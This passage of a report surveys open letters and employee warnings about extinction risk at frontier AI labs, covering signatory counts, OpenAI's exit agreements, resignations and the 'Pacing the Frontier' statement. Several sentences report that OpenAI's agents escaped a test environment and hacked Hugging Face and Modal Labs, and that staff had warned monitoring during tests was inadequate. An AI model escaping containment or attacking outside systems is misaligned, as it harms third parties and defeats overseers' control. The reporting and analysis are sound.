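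Musk may still have been sincere. He had warned about AI long before he had a company to protect, and a person who fears the technology may decide to build it himself if nobody else will stop. But a worried competitor and a cynical one would both have had good reason to sign. Outsiders can therefore learn very little from his signature about which he was, and it should not count as an independent opinion. His earlier warnings are better evidence of what he believed.

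Musk's later behaviour fits the commercial explanation a little better. In November 2025, when he was running his own frontier developer, xAI, FLI found nobody from the company among the signatories of its superintelligence statement. This is only weak evidence, because the two texts differ enough that he could consistently have supported one and not the other.

The case also shows a gap in how this report counts signatories. Musk had not announced xAI when he signed, so he does not count towards the overlap with frontier developers, although he had more to gain from a pause than an ordinary DeepMind researcher. The heads of smaller AI firms do not count either. Many signatories were academics with no product to sell, so one LessWrong commenter was exaggerating when he or she complained that most had "simply been outcompeted" by OpenAI. Removing Musk and the other competitors would have left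 most of the list intact, although the letter would have received less press.

### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

In its second text, from 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" with no time limit. The prohibition would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there was also "strong public buy-in". The text does not specify who would judge whether either condition had been met.

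The statement's introduction defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" mental tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which is FLI's launch announcement despite the later date on its website, requires only "most" tasks. A regulator would have to choose between the definitions, since a system could meet the looser one years before the stricter one.

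The list grew quickly. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800 signatories at the launch on 22 October. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction* reported more than 2,000 for the same day, perhaps because it included people who were not public figures. The total had reached 32,214 when thezvi wrote about the launch in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, and FLI's latest figure is above 134,000.

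Bengio, Russell, Wozniak and Harari signed again, and Hinton joined them. The best-known of the other signatories come from a much wider range of public life than in 2023. They include Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the American right, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Prince Harry and Meghan signed, as did the former Irish president Mary Robinson, two evangelical leaders and a papal adviser on AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called this the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. As with the non-specialists who signed the extinction statement, this breadth is evidence of wide support rather than technical opinion.

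The Future of Life Institute (FLI) searched the list of signatories for staff of eight AI companies and published the results in *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). It found six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI, none of them in company leadership. It found nobody from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. These are minimum figures, since FLI could easily have missed employees who didn't name their employer.

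The one company leader it found was Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese developer z.AI. He is an exception to the pattern of company leaders avoiding calls to stop. But his signature raises the same question as Musk's, because a ban on superintelligence would hold back the American companies ahead of z.AI as well as z.AI.

### The argument over the ban

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined OpenAI, called the statement counterproductive and silly. He argued that a ban would need global coordination to work, and that a global body strong enough to enforce one would itself be dangerous. He said he would have kept quiet if FLI had asked for superintelligence never to be built. He objected to the safety condition because he could not see how researchers could do the work needed to satisfy it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the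 text a "Stop AI" letter.

Defenders of the statement replied that people can agree on a goal before they agree on the means. Tegmark gave the example of child labour, which campaigners wanted to ban before anybody had settled the legal definition of a child or of labour. Ball answered that a ban on child labour is much easier to put into practice. He was right, but the comparison still shows that a demand can be reasonable before the details exist.

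thezvi, who signed, read the statement narrowly. On his reading, it forbids only steps with a substantial chance of leading directly to superintelligence, so anyone who thinks that superintelligence is far off should expect it to have almost no effect for years. Russell also said that it was not a ban "in the usual sense", just a requirement for adequate safety measures. These readings make the statement easier to accept, but they also show how much its signatories left open. For a company that says it intends to build superintelligence within a decade, even the narrow reading would eventually stop its main project.

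Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed, recalled hearing colleagues say they needed to "sell the public" on human-level AI, or people would be angry and not let them build it. This is one person's recollection, and he is a critic of the company. If it is accurate, some people at OpenAI saw public consent, FLI's second condition, as an obstacle to manage.

### Unions, religious groups and campaigners

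The broadest coalition with few ties to the industry formed in March 2026 around *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its website displays the logos of 42 organisations, counting Common Cause and its California branch separately. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the largest American union federation. The others include the Congress of Christian Leaders, the G20 Interfaith Forum Association, parents' groups, consumer advocates and Progressive Democrats of America.

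No frontier developer is among them. Employees of those developers may still have endorsed the declaration, because it was also open to individuals, but FLI does not display how many individuals endorsed it.

The declaration is a borderline extinction-risk statement. FLI's summary describes a choice between AI that replaces people and concentrates power in unaccountable institutions, and AI that strengthens human abilities, dignity and liberty. These concerns are mostly about work and power, so a teachers' union can share them without having an opinion on whether AI could kill everyone.

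The coalition also overlaps with the earlier campaigns more than its variety suggests. FLI endorsed the declaration, as did the campaign groups ControlAI and Pause AI, and Ekō, which had collected signatures for the superintelligence statement. The main newcomers are the unions and religious groups. The unions' support shows that opposition to the companies' plans does not depend on people inside those companies, but unions have their own stake in the matter, since employers may use AI to replace their members.

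### Why company leaders stayed off both texts

The table compares FLI's two calls to stop with the extinction statement.

| Text | What it would have required of a developer | Signatories from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Chief executives of these three companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training stronger models for at least six months | 3 found at launch | None |
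| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Nothing | 109 by October 2024 | All three |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Stop developing superintelligence until both conditions hold | 15 found by November 2025 | None |

The figures come from different stages of each list, but the contrast is too large for that to explain it. None of the three texts is legally binding, but a chief executive who signed a call to stop and then carried on would have looked absurd. Carrying on did not contradict the extinction statement.

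At an MIT event in April 2023, Altman explained why he rejected the pause letter. He said that it lacked technical nuance and that an earlier version had wrongly claimed OpenAI was already training GPT-5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, he added that the letter left out the safety problems of other things OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4. He agreed that safety standards had to rise as AI became more capable but, as Gizmodo reported, did not think the letter was "the optimal way to address it".

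Altman's complaint about the vague wording was fair. But he also said that OpenAI would not train GPT-5 "for some time", so a six-month pause might not have disrupted its plans much. OpenAI would still have had to let outsiders verify that it had stopped, and accept that they could ask it to stop again.

Demis Hassabis did not sign the pause letter either. Users on LessWrong pointed to an earlier interview in which he said that DeepMind would "potentially" have a responsibility to pause at some point. The remark suggests that he objected to the timing or the method, but it is not a stated reason for refusing to sign.

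FLI had a more sympathetic explanation. It believed that the companies would like a pause but felt that competition forced them to continue. Employees of the companies described much the same competitive pressure in July 2026 in *Pacing the Frontier*, which senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic did sign. It asked for the tools to slow AI development but did not ask any company to use them yet (Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*).

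People with no AI company to protect also refused to sign the pause letter, so commercial interest cannot be the whole explanation. thezvi considered the letter deeply flawed and declined, although he signed the other two texts. He was glad at first that it existed but later regretted this, because opponents used it for years to mock anyone who worried about AI. One LessWrong user refused because he did not believe any safety rules could make advanced AI safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Another feared that limiting model size would push researchers to look for more efficient methods, which he thought more dangerous.

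These objections have less force against the superintelligence statement, which is short and sets no deadline. OpenAI accepted part of the reasoning behind it. Its *AI progress and recommendations* described the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic and said that "obviously" nobody should deploy one without being able to align and control it. It also treated a slowdown of the whole field as a question for further study. But OpenAI's rule is about deployment rather than development, which FLI's statement addresses, so a company following it could still build a superintelligence and then decide whether it was safe to release.

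## Employees who warned against their own companies, 2024 to 2026

Very few people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic signed the calls to stop, and neither text accused a particular company. Criticising one's own employer is riskier, because a person can lose a job, friends at work and a large holding of shares. A handful of people did so in 2024, most of them after leaving, and by the autumn of 2026 current staff were doing so under their own names.

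### What the Right to Warn letter asked for

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter published in June 2024, states that AI companies have a great deal of information that outsiders cannot get about what their models can do and how well their safety measures work. According to the letter, the companies had only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. It concludes that, until governments oversee the companies effectively, the companies' employees are among the few people who can hold them to account.

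Ordinary whistleblower law didn't help much because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. For example, an engineer who thought the company had rushed a safety test would have had no illegal act to report.

The signatories asked the companies to commit to four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with financial benefits a person has already earned.
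2. They would give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. They would let staff voice these concerns openly, including to the public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

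The fourth principle is the most demanding, since a company that adopts it agrees to tolerate leaks. The signatories accepted that people should avoid releasing secrets unnecessarily and should first try an adequate anonymous process once one exists. But the letter doesn't specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, and an employer and a worried employee will probably disagree about that. Without the fourth principle, though, a company could satisfy the second by setting up a hotline and ignoring the reports it receives.

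California has since enacted part of the second. SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest developers to give staff who work on serious risks an anonymous internal reporting channel, and protects those staff when they report such risks to the authorities. The protection doesn't cover going to the press. Karl Koch founded an organisation to support insiders who are considering speaking out. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, the organisation began by surveying employees of frontier developers about the barriers they face.

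### Who signed and who withheld a name

Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who worked there and had previously worked at Anthropic.

| Employer and status in June 2024 | Named | Anonymous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| OpenAI, former | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind, current | 1 | 0 | 1 |
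| Google DeepMind, former | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **7** | **6** | **13** |

Only five of the 13 signatories worked for a frontier developer at the time, so the overlap is 38 per cent under the counting rules. The other eight were former employees. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter separately and don't count as signatories.

All four people still at OpenAI withheld their names, while five of the seven who had left gave theirs, probably because current staff had more to lose than former staff. They risked more than pay. Three months earlier, TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* had described staff who feared they would lose influence over company decisions if they spoke publicly. Losing that influence may matter more than losing a bonus to someone who took the job to make AI safer.

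Thirteen people are too few to support a more precise conclusion, and Nanda is an exception because he signed by name while still employed. He may have done so because Google was a safer company to criticise, because he was bolder than the others, or because he felt that a letter mostly from OpenAI people would embarrass OpenAI more than his own employer.

It is harder to explain why the two former OpenAI employees stayed anonymous, since they had no job there to protect. They most likely wanted to protect their shares in the company.

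### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity that vested over several years. Employees can normally keep vested equity when they leave. On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity.

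OpenAI's agreement was harsher than an ordinary severance deal, which offers extra money in return for silence, because people who refused to sign it risked losing pay for work they had already done. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in the spring of 2024 and refused to sign, told the New York Times that he had about $1.7 million of vested equity, most of what he owned.

The day after Piper's article, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI similar powers. The signatures make it harder to believe that he didn't know, though chief executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read closely. On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the promise, except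 where the company had made the same promise to them. It also dropped the clause from its standard exit papers.

OpenAI changed its exit agreements six days after they were exposed. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that public criticism from staff has achieved an impressive amount for the modest effort involved, partly because companies worry that employees will decide they work for the bad guys and leave. The change fits his argument well, since OpenAI made it without any new law or court order. When the Right to Warn letter appeared, Deccan Herald's *AI whistleblowers are stepping up. It's about time* (2024) cited changes in compensation policies as one reason oversight was improving.

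The letter's first demand was that every company adopt roughly what OpenAI had conceded 12 days earlier. It also covered "hindering any vested economic benefit", which would rule out excluding critics from share sales. Shares in a private company are hard to sell without the company's cooperation, so OpenAI could hurt a critic this way without cancelling anything. Perhaps the two anonymous former employees were worried about being excluded from a sale, or didn't yet trust OpenAI's new promise.

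Because of the secrecy clause, outsiders could not tell whether people who left OpenAI before 2024 and stayed silent were content or had signed away the right to complain. Their silence is therefore not evidence that they approved of what they had seen.

### The staff letter on SB 1047

In September 2024, three months after the Right to Warn letter, a much larger group of current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and others publicly disagreed with their employers. In a joint statement, they urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against severe harm and would have protected employees who reported dangers.

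Thirty-seven signatories, about a third of the total, worked for companies that opposed the bill. The rest were former employees or worked for a company that did not oppose it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, so their employees who signed were contradicting them. Anthropic employees who signed were going only a little further than their company, which had told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

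Even so, 37 is many more than the five current employees who had signed in June. Signing this statement was probably less risky, because it supported a bill, as people in any industry do, and didn't reveal secrets or accuse any company of wrongdoing. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher little known outside the industry, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked in pretraining research for three years, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. Six weeks before resigning, he had signed *Pacing the Frontier* as an Anthropic employee. He wrote in a series of posts on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" (reproduced in part in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks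 of AI* reported that the posts drew more than 100 million views within days.

Coxon said that the people building AI, including his colleagues, sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He said many executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press but admit their fear in private.

He then gave a different reason for each company to explain why they carry on. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed how much was at stake, and that people at Anthropic understood the risks well but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which carries a long Turkish translation of the posts, includes his objection that this is an arrogant bet for a private company to make on everyone's behalf.

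Coxon was better placed than most to report what colleagues believe, because he had worked at both companies and not on a safety team, where people mostly hear from others who chose the job because they were worried. But he gave no numbers, and "the people building AI" could mean nearly all of them or just those he talked to. His description of Anthropic may also be too flattering. thezvi writes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Anthropic's technical staff often show a greater sense of responsibility than people at other labs, but that much of the company does not share it and expects to muddle through because it is better run than its rivals.

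Coxon lost his Anthropic shares by resigning two months before he reached the six months of service required for any equity to vest, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He told her that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". She didn't report what the shares would have been worth. He still owns equity in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, but a wish to help OpenAI is a poor explanation of his posts, since he attacked both companies in the same sentence and wanted the whole industry to slow down.

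Coxon gave up shares that he would have earned by keeping quiet for another eight or nine weeks, and nobody was threatening him. Two years earlier, Kokotajlo had risked losing shares that he had already earned, a risk that ended when OpenAI changed its policy. Both were ready to lose money in order to speak freely, which makes it unlikely that they were advertising their employers.

Critics also questioned how much he could know. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon could be so sure "after six weeks on the job". Coxon had in fact been at Anthropic for four months, and Bremmer ignored his years at OpenAI. But four months is still a short time to judge a company, and Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried that the pressure to race might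 later lead it to cut corners or skip oversight steps.

That is hard to reconcile with the flat statement that neither company is acting responsibly, unless Coxon thinks, as he probably does, that taking part in the race is itself irresponsible. His posts describe no broken rule or concealed test, and he asked for changes that no company could make alone. He hoped that American developers would agree on a common pace, and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he thought even a temporary pause in improving models' capabilities might be necessary. His posts are good evidence of what some people inside the companies fear, but much weaker evidence of misconduct at Anthropic.

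### How people at the companies answered him

The most important reply came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had signed the extinction statement in 2023. He wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that he also conceded that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. He still believed the company was trying its best.

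Hubinger's figure does not quite confirm what Coxon wrote, because Hubinger's timeframe was ten years and Coxon's ended with the decade, about four years away. Someone can think that extinction is quite possible by 2036 but very unlikely by 2030.

Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called the fear a common sentiment among her peers and stressed that she was writing in a personal capacity. Her colleague Drake Thomas wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1 per cent higher chance of survival, and expected many others in the industry to feel the same. Zeteo asked whether they would still do so once Anthropic's planned stock market listing had made them rich. The question is fair, because nobody can sell Thomas that 1 per cent, so his offer put none of his money at risk. But he did put his name to an alarming statement about his employer's product shortly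 before the listing.

At OpenAI, Jason Wolfe was more guarded. He didn't know how likely literal extinction was, but he called the pace terrifying and thought humanity would need luck to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom OpenAI had appointed to its non-profit board that week, said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control down to an acceptable level. He is not an ordinary employee, but new board members rarely say this about their own companies.

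Ghaffary describes a wave of support from staff at several companies and names no employee who disputed Coxon's account. Employees who disagreed had little reason to contradict a former colleague during a public controversy, and reporters were looking for employees who were frightened. The lack of objections is therefore weak evidence of how many of the companies' thousands of employees share his view. The replies do show that some current employees in responsible positions sincerely share it.

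The companies didn't contradict him either. An Anthropic spokesperson told Ghaffary that the company had always been open about "unprecedented risks" and would welcome a lawful, verifiable way for the industry to pace its releases. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for stronger safeguards and possibly a coordinated slowdown. Neither spokesperson addressed the accusation that racing is irresponsible in itself.

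### The testimonies on frominside.ai

In late September 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do and why they behave as they do, published video interviews with current and former AI company employees on frominside.ai. It wanted the employees to reach people who don't follow arguments on social media, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and published 12 at first. The speakers below are those the press quoted most.

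| Speaker | Position in September 2026 | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | The chance of extinction is at least 10 per cent |
| Mary Phuong | Google DeepMind | Viewers should be suspicious of her, because the lab pays her |
| Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe | OpenAI | The companies are racing each other "kind of blindfolded" |
| Geoffrey Irving | Left OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction is about as likely as heads on a coin toss |
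| Daniel Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI | Probably nobody would control a superintelligence |
| Rosie Campbell | Left OpenAI | Staff found it harder to influence the company's direction |
| Jeffrey Ladish | Left Anthropic | AI development needs real government oversight |

The warnings from people who had left differed from the others' in content as well as strength. Irving told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how far they depend on one another and "could just stop unilaterally". Nanda, who stayed, says in the translation by Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* that he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk, and that his departure wouldn't stop the companies from building these systems. The second claim is surely true of any one researcher but less obviously true of several hundred, and believing it gives researchers a comfortable reason not to find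 out whether leaving together would make a difference.

Phuong's advice to distrust her is sensible but incomplete. Her salary gives her a reason to make AI sound powerful and a reason to avoid frightening customers and regulators, so viewers can't tell from the salary alone whether she is more likely to overstate or understate the risk.

The series does not show how common such views are. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade admits this on the site. Palisade found speakers through its own contacts, those who agreed to take part mostly had something they wanted to say, and members of safety teams are over-represented. Ladish, the only speaker from Anthropic, founded Palisade, so the series has nobody from Anthropic who is independent of Palisade.

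Several of the people who spoke out had also signed earlier texts. Nanda had signed the extinction statement and the Right to Warn letter. Irving had signed the extinction statement while at DeepMind, and Kokotajlo had signed the Right to Warn letter. Their consistency over several years suggests that they are sincere, but a count of people who have given warnings should include each of them only once.

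In his essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), Irving later put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent. By then he had also been chief scientist at the British government's AI safety institute. His experience makes the estimate worth hearing, but the gap between it and Nanda's "at least 10 per cent" shows how much these estimates depend on judgement, even among people who have done similar work at the same company.

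### Specific complaints and later departures

By September 2026, two current OpenAI employees, Wolfe and Ceron Uribe, had voiced general fears about AI under their own names, which none of the four then-current OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter had been willing to do. This willingness did not yet extend to specific complaints about the company.

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that OpenAI could release the models on time, and the employees said the company added no new precautions. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) saw the messages and reported on them in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, but did not name the two employees,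 who had no permission to speak publicly. The employees raised a detailed concern internally and outsiders learned of it only after the damage, which is close to the situation the Right to Warn signatories had in mind. Better monitoring might have prevented the attack.

Kokotajlo told Reuters that many former colleagues had contacted him privately since the attack to share their concerns. Nobody can check how many did or what they said, but one would expect people to write privately to someone who had already left if they still faced consequences for speaking openly.

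David Robinson explained his departure in more detail than Coxon and in less apocalyptic terms. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the writing of safety reports for 12 major model releases and helped to draft the framework the company uses to judge whether a model is too risky to release. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he criticised the company's culture. He argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing a system, finding the faults and then strengthening the safeguards makes regular failures inevitable, and that these failures get worse as models become more capable. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* quotes his conclusion that "the time for trial and error is over". He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection against any single mistake.

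An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was improving its security and monitoring, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* notes that it had recently done both. These examples show that OpenAI sometimes slows down, but they don't rebut Robinson's argument that it tends to act after something has gone wrong, since that summer's pauses followed incidents.

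thezvi points out that Robinson is not especially worried about extinction. Nor does every researcher who resigns leave for that reason. Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* lists Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, among the departures that preceded Coxon's. Turner does agree that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. But he left because of the company's contract with the Pentagon, which he said lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Shapira, in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*. A tally of safety resignations would therefore exaggerate the number of people who quit over extinction.

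By October some people were claiming that the public resignations were part of a coordinated campaign to make the public distrust AI and to bring in the government. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate* reports that the people accused denied it. Robinson said he had hired a public relations firm, Spitfire Strategies, but insisted that the decision to speak was his own. Former colleagues know one another, and Coxon's posts evidently encouraged others. This is a reason not to treat each new resignation as entirely separate evidence, but it would not make Robinson's account of OpenAI false.

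In the same week, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. It isn't publicly known whether they had been trying to warn anyone, so the case can't count as retaliation. It does show why the fourth demand of 2024 is difficult. An employee who takes confidential documents to expose a danger breaks the same rule as one who takes them for a worse reason, and the company decides what the motive was.

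Outside assessors might give employees another way to raise concerns. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November 2026 with four organisations that would examine its safety work from within. Former OpenAI safety researchers called the conditions unacceptable. One condition limits what employees can achieve by talking to the assessors. Apollo Research, one of the four, cannot publish anything based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

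## Pacing the Frontier, July 2026

Most employees who warned against their own companies acted alone or in small groups. But on 28 July 2026, more than a thousand people at competing AI companies, including Jacob Coxon, published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Only people who worked for AI companies could sign it, and two of their employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, endorsed it.

The statement came at a time of concern about AI. In June, Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause AI development. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios.

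### What the signatories asked for

The signatories fear that automated AI research could advance too fast for humans to control, and that competition would keep any company or country from slowing down alone. On the statement's website, they therefore ask the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

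The request covers only "automated AI development", meaning AI systems that help to design and train their successors. The signatories want tools, but leave open whether anyone should use them. They write "pace" rather than "pause" or "slow down". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi considers that word one of the cleverest choices in the text, because people could sign without believing it was time to slow down.

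The request opens by citing existing work on monitoring new models. Nate Soares read this as pretending that the companies had things under control. thezvi read it as a pitch to the White House, which is more likely. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the Trump administration had spent the previous two months deciding which models the companies could release. Export controls made two of Anthropic's models unavailable for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The same administration had argued that international rules would hobble the United States against China, so it made sense to present the request as a continuation of the administration's own policy.

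The signatories did not propose a law, describe the tools, or say what should trigger a slowdown or who should decide when it begins. Tim Fist, whose comments thezvi discusses, suggested starting with more government expertise, more transparency from the companies and better enforcement of export controls on chips.

Research shared by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and cited by thezvi suggests that an outsider can reproduce a model's internal calculations exactly if the operator reports enough detail. An inspector could then rerun a sample of a data centre's work to check whether the company had described it honestly. A slowdown would depend on such checks, because a company that can't verify what its rivals are doing has good reason to suspect that they haven't slowed down.

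### The organisers and their checks

Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the statement, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Bloomberg reported on the text before it was published, while employees were still circulating it. The first press reports already mention more than 1,000 signatories, over three-quarters of the latest total.

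Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) describes those who signed as "verified signatories". The obvious way to verify an employer is to confirm a work email address, as the Center for AI Safety did in 2023. A few named entries give only a first name or surname, so outsiders can't check them any better than the anonymous ones.

### How many signed, and from which companies

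The first-day breakdown comes from akrolsmir's private copy of the list. The staff numbers are the LinkedIn figures in Andrew Trask's tally from the same day.

| Employer | Signatories, 28 July 2026 | Share of the list | People listing the employer on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47.0% | 5,567 | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29.1% | 10,473 | 3.2% |
| Google | 191 | 16.8% | 10,219 (apparently DeepMind only) | Up to 1.9% |
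| Meta | 62 | 5.5% | No comparable figure | Unknown |
| Others | 18 | 1.6% | No comparable figure | Unknown |
| **Total** | **1,134** | **100%** | | |

The private copy appears to be accurate. A copy of the statement's website from the next day has the same 20 people at the top, in the same order and with the same titles. It shows only those 20 names, so it can't confirm the company totals, but two other counts are close to them. On the evening of 28 July, Trask found 546 people from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google. El Patagónico's *Más de 1.100 expertos en IA reclaman poner límites a su desarrollo* has slightly later figures of 550, 369 and 202, plus 73 for Meta.

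The number of signatories kept rising for a few days. The website listed 1,171 on 29 July, and thezvi's article of the same date gave 1,224. Le360 reported 1,273 on 30 July, and Willison reported 1,324 on 2 August, the latest exact figure. Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, gave the number as "more than 1,300" on 4 August.

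OpenAI gained the most names between akrolsmir's count and El Patagónico's, 39 compared with 17 for Anthropic. Some OpenAI staff may have waited to see what the company would do. But Meta did not endorse the statement, and its total grew proportionally faster, from 62 to 73, so the increases may reflect the publicity instead.

### What share of each company's staff signed

The share of staff who signed was about three times as high at Anthropic as at OpenAI. Anthropic's lead in the number of signatories was much smaller, because OpenAI has almost twice as many people.

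These shares are rough. LinkedIn includes people who have left a company without updating their profile, and omits those who don't use the site. Trask also counted signatories by searching the web page for each company's name, which would count any mention of the company in a comment. The table uses akrolsmir's totals instead, which lowers Anthropic's share from Trask's 9.8 per cent to 9.6 per cent.

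The Google figure has a bigger problem, because it appears to divide signatories from all of Google by the number of staff at DeepMind alone. The share of DeepMind's staff who signed is therefore probably below 1.9 per cent, and the share of Google's whole workforce is tiny. The share of Meta's workforce is also tiny, since Meta employs tens of thousands of people, most of them outside AI research.

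Later signatures can't have changed the companies' shares much. At most about 130 people signed between El Patagónico's count and the total of 1,324. If all of them had worked for Anthropic, its share would be about 12 per cent, and the same assumption for OpenAI gives just under 5 per cent.

### What can be inferred from the people who did not sign

The absence of a signature shows very little about any individual employee's views. Some of the thousands who didn't sign probably disagreed with the request. Others may not have seen it, disliked petitions, or thought AI policy was unrelated to their jobs. The shares in the table are minimum figures for agreement within each company.

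Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the "strong consensus" among such bitter rivals was a warning worth attention. About 4 per cent of the staff of three companies signed, which is not a consensus. His description fits the scientific leadership better, since the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Anthropic's chief science officer all signed. thezvi points out that far more than 4 per cent of the best-known people signed.

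The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's staff may be more worried, because the company recruits people who care about AI safety. But it may have mattered as much that Anthropic's chief executive signed and OpenAI's apparently did not. Staff risk little by signing a statement that their chief executive has signed, and a few may feel that they ought to.

Signatories could stay anonymous. By a hand count of akrolsmir's copy, about a third of Google's did, compared with about a quarter of Anthropic's and a sixth of OpenAI's. Google had not endorsed the statement, so its staff may have been more cautious. But fear of the employer can't be the main reason at Anthropic, where anonymous signatories were agreeing with their chief executive. Some people don't want strangers to find their names on a controversial list.

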